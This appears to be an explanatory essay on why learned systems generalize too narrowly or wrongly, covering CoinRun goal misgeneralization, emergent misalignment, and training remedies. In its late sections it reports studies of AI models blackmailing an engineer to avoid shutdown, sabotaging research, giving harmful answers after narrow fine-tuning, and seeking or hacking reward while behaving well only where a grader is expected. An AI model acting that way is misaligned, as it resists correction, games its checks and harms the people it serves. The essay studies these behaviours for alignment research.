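With a = 5 and b = 1, success on swapped objects in one group of tasks rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. This resembles raising the weight K on the sensory evidence in the lamp example. But Zhang and colleagues chose fixed values for a and b, whereas a system that weighs evidence by its precision should change the weights when the evidence becomes more or less reliable.

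In the same group of tasks, the unadjusted π0.5 reached the moved object 22% of the time. The gripper usually closed at the old place and sometimes on the object, which looks more like a choice between two locations, as in Gershman, Blei and Niv's model of old and new causes, than like a weighted average. The success rate therefore should not be read as a weight either. If π0.5 were blending expectation and evidence with a K of 0.22, the gripper would travel 22% of the way to the new place every time, or 6.6 cm towards an object that had moved 30 cm.

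A proper test would vary the reliability of the camera image and the spread of the training positions independently, as Fazioli and colleagues varied base rates and contrast for people. Suppose the bottle's position varies during training with a standard deviation of 4 cm, and the camera image locates it with an error of 2 cm. The ideal K is 16/(16 + 4), or 0.8, so if the bottle stands 5 cm to the right of its average position, the arm should aim 4 cm to the right of that average. If blurring the image doubles the error to 4 cm, K falls to 0.5 and the arm should aim 2.5 cm to the right. With the same blur, a training spread of 8 cm would bring K back to 0.8.

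The network would have to be trained on both varied positions and varied blur, because a model trained on only one layout can't learn how much positions vary. Researchers would need to measure separately how accurately the network locates the bottle in a blurred image, for the same reason that experiments on people need a separate measure of sensory noise. They would also have to record where the first movement is aimed. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, attention to the object grew as the gripper approached it, especially through the wrist camera, so the final position would reflect later corrections as well as the initial weighting.

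Such a test could distinguish between mechanisms that can produce the same success rate. A network with a broad prior would aim close to the bottle even after training on a narrow range of positions. A network with high and inflexible precision would aim close to the bottle even when the image was badly blurred. Existing benchmarks already include some parts of such a test. Fei and colleagues combined changes in pairs, including sensor noise, and found that two changes together generally hurt OpenVLA-OFT's performance more than their separate effects would predict. But they recorded only whether each attempt succeeded, which doesn't show whether an arm missed by 3 cm because the network relied on its expectations or because it couldn't detect the object's position.

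## What goals agents learn when training arrangements vary too little

The robot arms in the previous section trained on a single layout, so both their movements and their targets could become tied to it. Researchers can separate the two by varying everything in training except the target's position. An agent trained this way learns skills that work in new surroundings, so researchers can tell from its mistakes which feature of the target it learned to pursue.

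### A coin that never moved

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* describes the original rules of CoinRun, the game that Cobbe and colleagues used to test agents on new levels. The character starts at the far left of every level, a single coin lies at the far right, and collecting it brings the only reward. An agent that has learned to collect coins will therefore score the same as one that has learned to run right, however many new levels they play.

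In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) checked whether agents had learned to seek the coin or the end of the level. They trained the agents on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still got past obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

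Counting coins can hide this behaviour, because a character that runs right often bumps into the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A program that chose at random between three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%. The agent's small advantage could come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports that making the coin invisible barely changed an agent's reward.

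When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, agents became much more likely to go for the coin in the test. Randomizing the coin's position in more levels made this more likely still.

The two-cue learner described earlier suggests why such a small share can be enough. With equal priors, it split its weight evenly between object and location. If one of its 50 examples (2%) shows the object somewhere else, the best weights become 0.66 for the object and 0.33 for the location. With 100,000 examples, 2% means 2,000 exceptions. The object's weight then rises above 0.99, because the weights in this learner depend on the number of exceptions and hardly at all on their share.

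Armstrong and colleagues also tested a proprietary method from the company Aligned AI. Their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins without receiving any reward. The method then proposed two possible goals, which amounted to reaching the right-hand end and reaching the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. After more training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, a modest gain over 59.13%. This gain required only that one choice and the unrewarded exploration.

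The agents' reward predictions also show that the training data alone did not determine the mistake. Langosco and colleagues' agents had an "actor" that chose movements and a "critic" that predicted future reward and guided the actor's learning. The critic predicted high reward near the end of a level whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's prediction peaked just before the wall, where the coin used to be, but the actor ran straight through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right, although both had learned from the same levels.

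### Other things that stayed the same

In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, agents had to guide a mouse to cheese in a maze. Agents trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. The researchers then trained new agents with the cheese placed at random in larger and larger regions around the corner. Agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

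Shah and colleagues needed much less variation in CoinRun, where agents that trained with the coin somewhere in the last fifth of each level could later find it anywhere. This may be because ignoring the target loses more reward in CoinRun. A character that runs right can jump over a coin near the end and miss the reward, whereas a mouse that goes to the corner first is already close to the cheese.

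In a second maze, Langosco and colleagues trained the agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a random place. When they then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. This was a mistake only if the designers cared about lines rather than yellow things, and nothing in training indicated which they cared about. The agent favoured colour because of its inductive bias.

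An agent can also learn an unintended goal when training contains evidence against it. In the game Keys and Chests, the agent received a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

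Shah and colleagues found something similar in a game where agents collect apples, avoid monsters, and can pick up shields. Only apples brought a reward. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps almost always had monsters around, so shields were valuable. When these agents were tested in episodes of 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, and collected fewer apples as a result. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced periods without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200.

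### Four responses to a changed scene

One of Shah and colleagues' agents failed in two different ways. It had to visit coloured spheres in an order it was not given, and it had learned to follow a partner that visited them in the correct order. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the partner with one that always took a wrong order, the agent moved skilfully around the obstacles, followed the partner and was penalised repeatedly. Its input included the penalties, so it had the information it needed to stop following.

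Shah and colleagues call the first failure a capability failure and the second goal misgeneralization. By their definition, an agent misgeneralizes its goal if it could carry out the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after brief retraining, but behaves in a way that fits some other goal. The definition doesn't require the agent to represent that goal internally or desire it.

Over-specific generalization and goal misgeneralization are easy to confuse, because the score drops in both. They differ in what carries over to the new scene:

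| What the agent does | Example | What carries over | Kind of generalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops functioning | The sphere agent gets stuck when its view is upside down | Almost nothing | Over-specific |
| Repeats the old movement | A robot arm closes its gripper where the bottle used to be | The movement | Over-specific |
| Competently pursues something that used to accompany the goal | The CoinRun agent runs past the coin to the end | The skill, with the wrong feature as its target | Goal misgeneralization |
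| Pursues the goal | An agent that saw coins in varied places goes to the coin | The skill and the right feature | Intended |

An agent that runs past the coin treats the new level as a variant of the old ones and is wrong only about which feature of those levels mattered, since it still applies everything it learned about jumping and avoiding enemies.

Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization requires fairly varied training. With too little variety, agents tend to memorize action sequences that fail when something changes. Varying the levels but not the coin's position can therefore prevent over-specific skills but leave a competent agent with the wrong goal. This can be worse than having over-specific skills, since the sphere agent scored far below an agent that moved at random when it was paired with the misleading partner.

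A robot arm that closes on empty air could be repeating a movement or trying to reach a fixed place. Starting the arm in a different pose would help distinguish the two, because an arm trying to reach a place should still get there, while an arm repeating a movement should end up somewhere else. π0 rarely succeeded from new starting poses in LIBERO-Plus, even though the target had not moved, so pursuing a fixed place cannot be its only problem.

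Langosco and colleagues turned this idea into a formal measure on a 20-by-20 grid. They calculated how probable a path would be if it came from an agent heading for some square, and how probable if it came from a simple device that reacts only to what is in front of it. Paths from random starting points to the goal's old position got a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. Paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route got 0.07. The measure separated the two kinds of failure, but the researchers generated the paths from their own rules, not from trained networks. The calculation also quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

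The theories of autism are most useful for explaining why an agent stops functioning. If a learner treats a whole scene as new because one object has moved, as Van de Cruys and colleagues' theory implies, it has no old skill to apply. McClelland's conjunctive coding has the same consequence, because units that respond only to familiar combinations do not activate in the new scene.

A repeated movement fits the theories less well, because a learner that gives heavy weight to sensory input should notice that the bottle is gone.

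None of the theories explains goal misgeneralization. When the weight K is near 1, the lamp formula accurately estimates where the coin is, but an accurate estimate doesn't make the coin the agent's goal. Weaker priors don't explain it either, since broadening the two-cue learner's priors equally hardly changed how it divided its weight between object and location. An explanation would have to show why one feature becomes the goal and another does not, and theories about the balance between expectation and sensation were never meant to do that.

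The nearest parallel in the experiments with autistic people is a shortcut on a test. Swettenham's autistic participants, for example, may have solved the false-belief story without reasoning about beliefs. But non-autistic people use shortcuts too, and using one doesn't give a child a different goal in life.

### Language models that change too little or too much

Language models can pick up an unintended goal from a handful of examples. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Every expression had exactly two unknowns, and the model in the examples always asked for their values before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when a user asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it first asked what 6 was. This behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question before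 answering, which was consistent with all ten examples.

Alignment training aims to make a model behave as its developers intend. It faces the same difficulty on a larger scale, because its examples cannot cover every situation. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange someone's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. It might have learned to book restaurants rather than arrange whatever its user prefers, and nobody would notice until the user asked for a video call. They point out that countless features of the world stay fixed throughout any training run.

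Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape the character of Anthropic's Claude models often change their behaviour only in narrow contexts. This sounds like over-specific generalization, although a model might instead have learned a broad rule that applies only in situations resembling its training.

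The effects of training can also spread much too widely. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered emergent misalignment, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarizes. They further trained language models on answers containing code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Qureshi, introducing an interview with the alignment researcher Owain Evans, gives examples of what small changes to training data can do. One model suggested stealing cargo from ships, and another put Hitler's cabinet on the guest list for a historical dinner party.

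In Betley and colleagues' experiment, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code when the request made clear that it was for teaching, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. A plausible explanation is that the original examples fitted two rules, "write insecure code" and "act against the user's interests". The teaching examples don't support the second rule, because the user asked for insecure code and got it.

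If this explanation is right, emergent misalignment resembles the CoinRun result. In both cases the training examples fitted a narrow rule and a broader one, or an intended feature and an accompanying one, and the learner's inductive bias determined which it learned. The explanation would also mean that no single setting makes language models generalize too narrowly or too widely. How far a change spreads seems to depend on what the examples have in common and which of those common features the model represents most readily. A model trained on a great deal of fiction and online argument may already have a simple representation of a malicious speaker, but no equally simple one of the character its developers intend. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why bad behaviour sometimes spreads further than good behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why*, a study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*,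 examines how far good behaviour can spread.

### Whether overfitting is the main obstacle

If alignment training fails because models overfit their examples, the theories that link autism to overfitting might be useful. Some alignment researchers doubt that overfitting is the main problem. They point out that a model's abilities usually carry over to new situations, even though they come from the same kind of training. They argue that the preference for simple solutions that protects abilities from overfitting should protect alignment too, so any difference in how well the two generalize needs another explanation.

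One proposed explanation is that many more kinds of training produce ability than produce good values. Reasoning well helps with nearly every training task, including tasks that contain errors or that the designers have misunderstood, whereas good values help only if the training rewards exactly those values. If human raters slightly prefer agreeable answers to sincere ones, the model that scores best will be somewhat insincere, because it has correctly learned what the flawed ratings reward.

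They also argue that abilities tend to correct themselves. A model with a faulty shortcut for calculating logarithms will eventually get a result that contradicts something else, such as a program that doesn't run, and can then trace the mistake. A model with slightly wrong values has no such check. It may examine its motives and decide to change them, but it will judge them by the values it already has. It could correct itself if it valued being what its developers intended, but training would have to instil that value first.

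The argument is persuasive about why errors in values may last, but it explains less about why training so often changes behaviour only in narrow contexts. Emergent misalignment also complicates the claim that values are a narrow target, since a small set of examples shifted a model's behaviour across many unrelated topics. But the behaviour changed for the worse, which doesn't show that good values would spread as easily.

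Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, give a mathematical reason why training might produce the wrong values even if the data specify the right ones perfectly. Their reasoning comes from singular learning theory, which describes how a Bayesian learner chooses between solutions of different complexity. Suppose one solution is simple but slightly wrong and another is complex but right. After n examples, leaving out smaller terms, the learner's preference for the simple solution is:

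log odds = (complexity gap) × log n − (loss gap) × n

The complexity gap is how much more complex the right solution is than the simple one, as measured by the local learning coefficient. The loss gap is how much worse the simple solution does on an average example. When the number of training examples, n, is small, the complexity term can dominate, so training favors the simple solution despite its errors. The loss term grows with n and the complexity term only with log n, so training eventually favors the right solution if the simple one makes any errors.

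CoinRun can serve as an illustration. Let the complexity gap between "go to the coin" and "run right" be 10, and suppose running right adds 1 to the loss in every level with a moved coin and nothing elsewhere. These numbers are invented, but they show how the outcome depends on the training levels:

| Training levels with a moved coin | Loss gap | Levels needed before "go to the coin" wins |
|---|---|---|
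| None | 0 | It never wins |
| 0.2% | 0.002 | About 55,000 |
| 2% | 0.02 | About 4,200 |
| 20% | 0.2 | About 280 |

If the coin never moves, training on more levels only strengthens the agent's preference for running right. With 100,000 levels, moving the coin in a few of them is enough to reverse that preference.

The formula holds for Bayesian learners with many examples, whereas engineers train networks by adjusting the weights step by step. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite one experiment in which the two kinds of learning behaved alike. Small networks first approached a simpler solution that generalized, then settled on a more complex one that had lower loss but had memorized the training data. A preference for simplicity can therefore prevent overfitting in one task and favour a shortcut in another. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect it to do harm when networks learn human values,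 because values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions that a crude rule can omit with little increase in loss. Their argument is theoretical, and they present no experiment in which a language model learned simpler values for this reason.

An overfitted model does worse on new examples of the same kind as its training data, while a model that has learned a wrong rule does well on those and fails only when the kind of example changes. The CoinRun agents could get through levels they had never seen, so overfitting doesn't explain why they ignored the coin. To find out whether overfitting explains the narrow changes that Lindsey describes, one could check whether Claude's behaviour also fails to change in new conversations that closely resemble the training ones.

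More examples of the same kind and stronger regularization are standard treatments for overfitting, but neither corrects a wrong rule that already fits the examples. A stronger preference for simplicity could even make the problem worse. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues see this risk in the methods engineers use to compress models for phones and robots, because these methods trade some accuracy for simplicity.

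## Which changes to training help networks handle rearrangement

The most direct way to teach a network that an object's position doesn't matter is to move the object during training. When engineers vary a simulated scene at random, they call it domain randomization. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World* (Tobin et al., 2017) trained a network to locate objects using only simulated images with random, unrealistic textures. The network then located real objects with an accuracy of about 1.5 cm. Because the textures kept changing, it could not rely on them.

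Moving objects around during training helps networks handle new positions, just as those textures helped them handle new appearances. It has the best support of any change described here because it improved both the skills of robot arms trained on scattered layouts and the goals learned by CoinRun agents that saw the coin in random places.

Training doesn't have to include every combination of features. If a scene has 20 features, each with two equally likely values, such as left or right, there are about a million possible scenes. But if the features vary independently, the chance that any of the 190 pairs of features matches in all of 20 random scenes is less than 0.02%. A few scenes are therefore enough to break the accidental links between features, provided the simulator varies those features. A feature that nobody thought to vary stays linked to the goal, however many scenes the network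 sees.

The closest parallel in experiments with autistic people would be training with targets in many places. Harris and colleagues reduced repetition but did not try this.

### Penalties and noise

Weight decay, dropout and injected noise take less work because they don't require new scenes. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units at each training step, so the network can't depend on any one of them. Cobbe and colleagues found that weight decay and dropout each improved their agents' scores on new CoinRun levels.

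When an agent learns by trial and error, noise disturbs its actions as well as its learning, so it plays worse and collects worse examples to learn from. In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019) switched the noise off while the agent was acting and kept it for part of the learning. They combined this with an information bottleneck, which penalizes a network for retaining more information about its input than it needs. Their agents outperformed the best earlier methods on new CoinRun levels.

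The coin was at the end of every level in both studies, so the higher scores could not show which goal the agents had learned.

The two-cue learner suggests that dropout would not have helped with that. Removing each cue 10% of the time and scaling up the remaining signals to compensate adds a penalty of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, times the sum of the squared weights. That penalty is smallest when object and location share the weight equally, so dropout encourages the learner to keep relying on location. An information bottleneck could be worse, because one cue is redundant when object and location always agree, and the bottleneck's penalty does not favour keeping the object.

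Weight decay can also have a delayed effect called grokking. A small network memorizes arithmetic problems and fails on new ones, but begins to solve new ones after much more training. According to *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), an essay by the independent writer Gwern, stronger regularization makes this more likely, and weight decay is particularly effective. Large weights make memorization easier, so the pressure to shrink them eventually favours a general method. That method is correct in arithmetic, but in CoinRun levels with a fixed coin, "run right" is also a general method, and it can fail when the coin is moved.

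These methods correspond to the weak-prior and low-noise accounts of autism, which also do not easily explain why a learner relies on the wrong feature.

### Separating objects from positions

A network can't easily learn to ignore an object's position if it represents object and position together. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method that divides an image among a small number of "slots", each of which comes to represent one object. Each patch of the image divides its attention among the slots in shares that add up to 1, so if one slot has 90% of a patch, only 10% remains for the others. The network then updates each slot using mainly the patches in which that slot has a large share, and repeats the process a few times. Networks trained on scenes with up to six objects could handle scenes with up to ten when given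 more slots.

A slot of this kind still mixes what an object is with where it is. *Invariant Slot Attention* (Biza, van Steenkiste and colleagues, 2023) gave each slot its own frame of reference, so that it describes an object's parts relative to the object's centre. Suppose a bottle is centred at 30 cm and its cap is at 38 cm. When the bottle moves to 50 cm, the cap moves to 58 cm but is still 8 cm from the centre. The description of the bottle therefore stays the same, and a separate number records the move.

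This is the opposite of the conjunctive coding that McClelland proposed for autism, because what the network learns about the bottle can apply wherever the bottle stands. It also resembles the separate beliefs about "what" and "where" that Parr and colleagues attribute to human vision.

Still, a network that has the right information may not use it. π0.5 could find the moved object in the camera image but usually reached for the old place. Separate representations don't solve the two-cue learner's problem, since its cues were already separate. They do let an engineer who knows which number holds the position add noise to only that number. Singh and Kanjilal combined an explicit list of positions with scattered layouts, so their success can't be credited to the list alone.

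### Learning which errors to discount

The change that most resembles a remedy for high and inflexible precision is to let a network estimate how reliable each training example is. The variance heads mentioned earlier do this. For each example, the network pays a cost of:

error² / (2 × predicted variance) + ½ × log(predicted variance)

A higher predicted variance makes the first term of the loss smaller and the second larger. The loss is lowest when the predicted variance equals the typical squared error, so the network learns to predict a high variance where large errors are common.

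A variance head changes how much the network learns from each example. In ordinary training, an example's pull on the network's answer is proportional to its error, so an error of 2 pulls four times as hard as an error of 0.5. With a variance head, the pull is the error divided by the predicted variance. If the predicted variances for these two examples settle at 4 and 0.25, the error of 2 has a pull of 0.5 and the error of 0.5 has a pull of 2.

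This is what a learner should do if the large errors are accidents. But a network can also predict a high variance for examples it hasn't learned yet, and then training does little to correct its errors on them. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) describes this failure and recommends a compromise, which is to multiply each example's loss by the square root of its predicted variance. This would give both of the errors described above a pull of 1.

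This failure is especially likely with rearranged scenes because they are rare in training and produce large errors at first. When one of the two-cue learner's 50 examples showed the object in a new place, the learner gave the object a weight of 0.66 and the location 0.33. If it treats that example as having a noise variance of 4 instead of 1, the weights become 0.55 and 0.44. With a variance of 25, they are almost equal, because the learner has discounted the only example that shows which cue matters.

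The high-precision account attributes over-specific learning to giving every error a high weight. The example shows that a learner can become just as dependent on location when it gives too few errors a high weight. Distinguishing errors that reflect noise from errors the learner could correct helps it handle rearrangement.

### Training where the agent falls furthest short

One way to make that distinction is to compare an agent with the best possible agent in the same situation. The shortfall is called regret:

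regret = best achievable score − the agent's score

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use regret to choose training levels. Their main example resembles Langosco and colleagues' maze, in which a mouse looks for cheese. The cheese is usually in one corner, so only levels where it is elsewhere distinguish "go to the cheese" from "go to the corner".

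Standard training maximizes the average score over a fixed mixture of levels. Suppose reaching the cheese scores 1, missing it scores 0, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.99. In practice, training stops once an agent is close to optimal, so if a shortfall of 0.02 is acceptable, training can stop with this mouse. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of levels after deployment, the mouse's average falls to 0.10. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that an agent with the wrong goal can pass as good enough whenever the share of levels that distinguish that goal from the right one is no larger than the acceptable shortfall.

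The alternative, called minimax regret, adds an adversary that chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 1 in mazes where the cheese is not in the corner, so the adversary keeps presenting those mazes until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

The guarantee holds because the agent in the basic setting can see which level it is in, so some policy does as well as possible in every level and has zero regret. An agent within 0.02 of that ideal therefore has an expected regret of at most 0.02 in any level, however common that level later becomes, so it can't just go to the corner.

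How much variation is enough depends partly on how long training continues. In the two-cue learner, the number of exceptions mattered more than their share because the calculation assumed that training continued until it reached the exact optimum. When training stops earlier, the share matters too, because rare mistakes add little to the average loss. Even so, Langosco and colleagues' agents became much more likely to seek the coin when it moved in 2% of levels. This is consistent with the theorem, which shows which outcomes standard training permits but doesn't predict which will occur.

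In grid-world experiments, domain randomization produced agents that pursued the wrong goal, while methods that estimate regret did so less often. In one environment, the regret-based methods still worked when only 1% of levels distinguished the wrong goal from the intended one. They didn't always find the policy the theory calls for, but the more advanced methods failed less often.

An adversary that only looked for low scores would be less useful, because it could choose mazes where walls cut off the cheese and no agent can learn what to pursue. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training on the lowest-scoring levels can still produce the wrong goal when no agent can score well on some levels. Regret is zero in a maze with unreachable cheese, because even the best possible score is zero. Regret therefore separates avoidable errors from unavoidable ones, which is close to what Van de Cruys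 and colleagues think a learner has to do. It also puts more weight on rare but correctable errors, whereas a variance head puts less weight on them.

The guarantee holds only if the designers can train in the distinguishing levels and the reward is right in those levels. In a simulator, designers can usually create such levels by moving the cheese. A company that trains an assistant has no list of every situation in which helpfulness differs from some stand-in for it, and human raters may judge the unusual cases badly.

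### Teaching a language model reasons

Anthropic's experiments on its Claude models come closest to testing these remedies in a language model. Earlier research had shown that models from several companies sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of reducing such behaviour, mostly using Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose initial training ended before the dilemmas were published.

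They averaged results from three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime. In some training sets the model faced dilemmas like those in the tests, while in another it only advised users facing their own dilemmas.

| Additional training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Harmful choices in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well (30 million tokens) | 15% |
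| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its values | about 3% |
| The same approach with 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users about their dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice without a final rewrite | 19% |

For the rewrite, Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. The contrast between 1% and 19% shows that the quality of the answers made most of the difference, and that the topic of the advice alone was not enough.

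Training the model on giving advice was much less like the tests than training it on the practice dilemmas, because the model had no chance to blackmail anyone while giving advice. The advice training was also much more efficient, and the resulting model did better overall on a separate automated audit of misaligned behaviour. Training on the practice dilemmas improved the test results but not the results of separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider that dangerous because developers lose a warning sign while the underlying problem remains.

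Their result suggests that overfitting does not explain why alignment training fails. The model did well on test dilemmas that were similar but not identical to the practice ones, where an overfitted model would have failed. The practice dilemmas seem to have taught it a rule that was correct for one kind of situation but did not extend to others. A model can behave well in a dilemma for many reasons, and an explanation narrows them down. This interpretation fits the numbers, but the explanations were part of the model's visible answers and may not reflect the process that produced its choice.

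Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original failures to gaps in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's training in good behaviour consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. When the tests gave it tools and a dramatic plot, they think it fell back on what it had learned from text about AI characters, many of them from science fiction. Consistent with this, it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary training conversations substantially reduced the harmful choices, even though the tools were of no use in those conversations. This is a small-scale form of domain randomization, because it stops the model from associating good behaviour with the absence of tools.

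They also changed what the model expected of AI characters by training it on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs that behave admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on the documents. Similarly, the two-cue learner relied on different cues after identical examples when it started with different priors.

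Once an experimenter had stated the rule, autistic participants usually used a prior as other participants did. Haker and colleagues recommend explicit definitions of abstract concepts. Teaching a model principles looks like a similar remedy, but that similarity gives no reason to think that Claude and an autistic person had the same difficulty.

OpenAI also found evidence that good behaviour can spread. It used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) to strengthen a model's beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. The model improved on dozens of tests, including in areas the training had not covered, and the gains persisted despite attempts to provoke bad behaviour. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results with an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but got much weaker results with two other models, perhaps because its synthetic training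 data was not good enough for them or because newer models have less room to improve. OpenAI's training data is not public, so nobody outside the company can tell what made it work.

### Savants and very large networks

Gwern's essay proposes a more radical change, intended to make networks generalize as people do. It begins by noting that language models can memorize pages of text after one reading yet make simple mistakes a person wouldn't, while people forget most of what they read but abstract well from little data.

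Gwern writes that savants, who have an exceptional skill alongside serious cognitive difficulties, seem like "the 'LLM version' of humans". The essay's main case is Kim Peek, who reportedly memorized every book read to him from the age of 16 to 20 months but could not explain many common proverbs. It also discusses Solomon Shereshevsky, who had an extraordinary memory but trouble recognizing faces, because he remembered exactly how each one had looked before. Gwern suggests that an injury that weakens the brain's higher-level processes exposes a simpler kind of learning that relies on massive memorization.

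Most autistic people are not savants, and the essay describes Peek as non-autistic. The comparison is therefore not evidence about autism, although it has the same theme as Van de Cruys and colleagues' theory and also refers to Borges's Funes. It is also weak evidence about memory and abstraction in general, because it draws on people who became famous for an unusual combination of the two. Gwern acknowledges that in experiments on spaced repetition, better memorization seems to help understanding.

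The proposed remedy is to make memorization unstable. A network's possible weights can be pictured as a landscape whose valleys are solutions with low error. In Gwern's account, memorized solutions lie in narrow valleys because they need precise weights, while general methods lie in wide ones. Near the bottom of a valley, each training step multiplies the network's distance from the bottom by 1 − (learning rate × curvature). With a learning rate of 0.05, this factor is 0.95 in a wide valley of curvature 1, so the network settles. In a narrow valley of curvature 100, the factor is −4, so each step moves the network to the opposite side, four times as far from the bottom, and it soon leaves the valley, which Gwern calls catapulting.

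A full-scale version would have more than 10 trillion weights, and possibly more than 100 trillion, compared with roughly 1 trillion for GPT-4 by the essay's estimate. It would train on about 100 million words, far fewer than current models use, chosen for variety and with repetition removed. The learning rate would rise and fall in cycles, so that the network alternately escapes from old solutions and settles into new ones. The extra weights are meant to provide smooth paths between solutions. Gwern suggests that nobody has found the method partly because such a network would look like a failure for much of its training.

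Gwern also proposes smaller tests. Researchers could train small models on arithmetic, set aside the hardest 0.1% of problems, and check whether catapulting makes accuracy on those problems improve faster with more training. They could also check whether catapulting makes a small image classifier resistant to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a network.

For alignment, the expected benefit is that a network trained on a large amount of text about morality would learn the values behind the text instead of memorizing fragments of it. It would then do the right things for the right reasons and keep doing them in new situations. Gwern doesn't claim this would solve alignment in general, but thinks it could produce a "genuinely moral AI" as a starting point. Such a network might also be easier to inspect because it would contain fewer special cases.

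The essay's confidence label is "unlikely". Its proposal is untested at the scale it calls for, and Gwern found essentially no research on language models with more than 10 trillion weights. Much of the essay's evidence about brittle models comes from GPT-4 and earlier systems. GPT-6 Astra's success with rearranged scenes suggests that part of the gap has since narrowed.

Catapulting favors general methods, but a general method can serve the wrong goal. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues' worry about simplicity applies here, since a network driven towards simple solutions could learn a crude version of morality and apply it everywhere. The varied training text would help more than the learning rate, because only the text can contain cases that contradict the crude version.

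### What spreads when training is varied

One risk of varied training is that the model learns to work out what the grader will reward. Training on many tasks favors strategies that work in all of them over skills that work in only one. Suppose a model has 1,000 training steps, divided equally among its tasks. With 10 tasks, a skill useful for only one task gets 100 steps of practice, and with 1,000 tasks it gets one. A strategy that helps with every task, such as careful reasoning or working out what the grader will reward, gets all 1,000 steps in both cases.

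Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical framework describing which pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including seeking reward.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses similar pressures with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread in a population. One part of the equation measures selection, in which a trait that correlates with success becomes more common, whether or not it causes the success. Suppose 10% of a model's answers involve reasoning about the grader and earn an average reward of 0.8, while the rest average 0.6. If each kind of answer grows in proportion to its reward, the share that involves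 reasoning about the grader rises to 12.9% (0.08/0.62) after one round.

The researchers tested the equation by tracking features inside a model while it trained on school mathematics problems. Whether a feature initially correlated with reward was associated with the direction in which selection moved it, although the size and course of the change varied. Information about the location of the robot's bottle spread through a network in much the same way, because the location accompanied what mattered.

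Rearranging objects can remove the correlation between the bottle and its location, but it cannot remove the correlation between doing a task well and being rewarded for it, as long as the reward is accurate. A model that seeks reward would also have no regret in any training level, so training for minimax regret would not remove reward seeking. Broader generalization therefore helps only if the model generalizes the right goal.

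Good behaviour during training doesn't prove that a model will behave well elsewhere. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn reward and acts on it, from reward-hacking, in which it earns reward in a way its designers didn't intend. For example, a model might consider cheating on a programming test, conclude that a grader would probably notice, and write honest code. This model is seeking reward without hacking it, and could act differently where it expects no grader.

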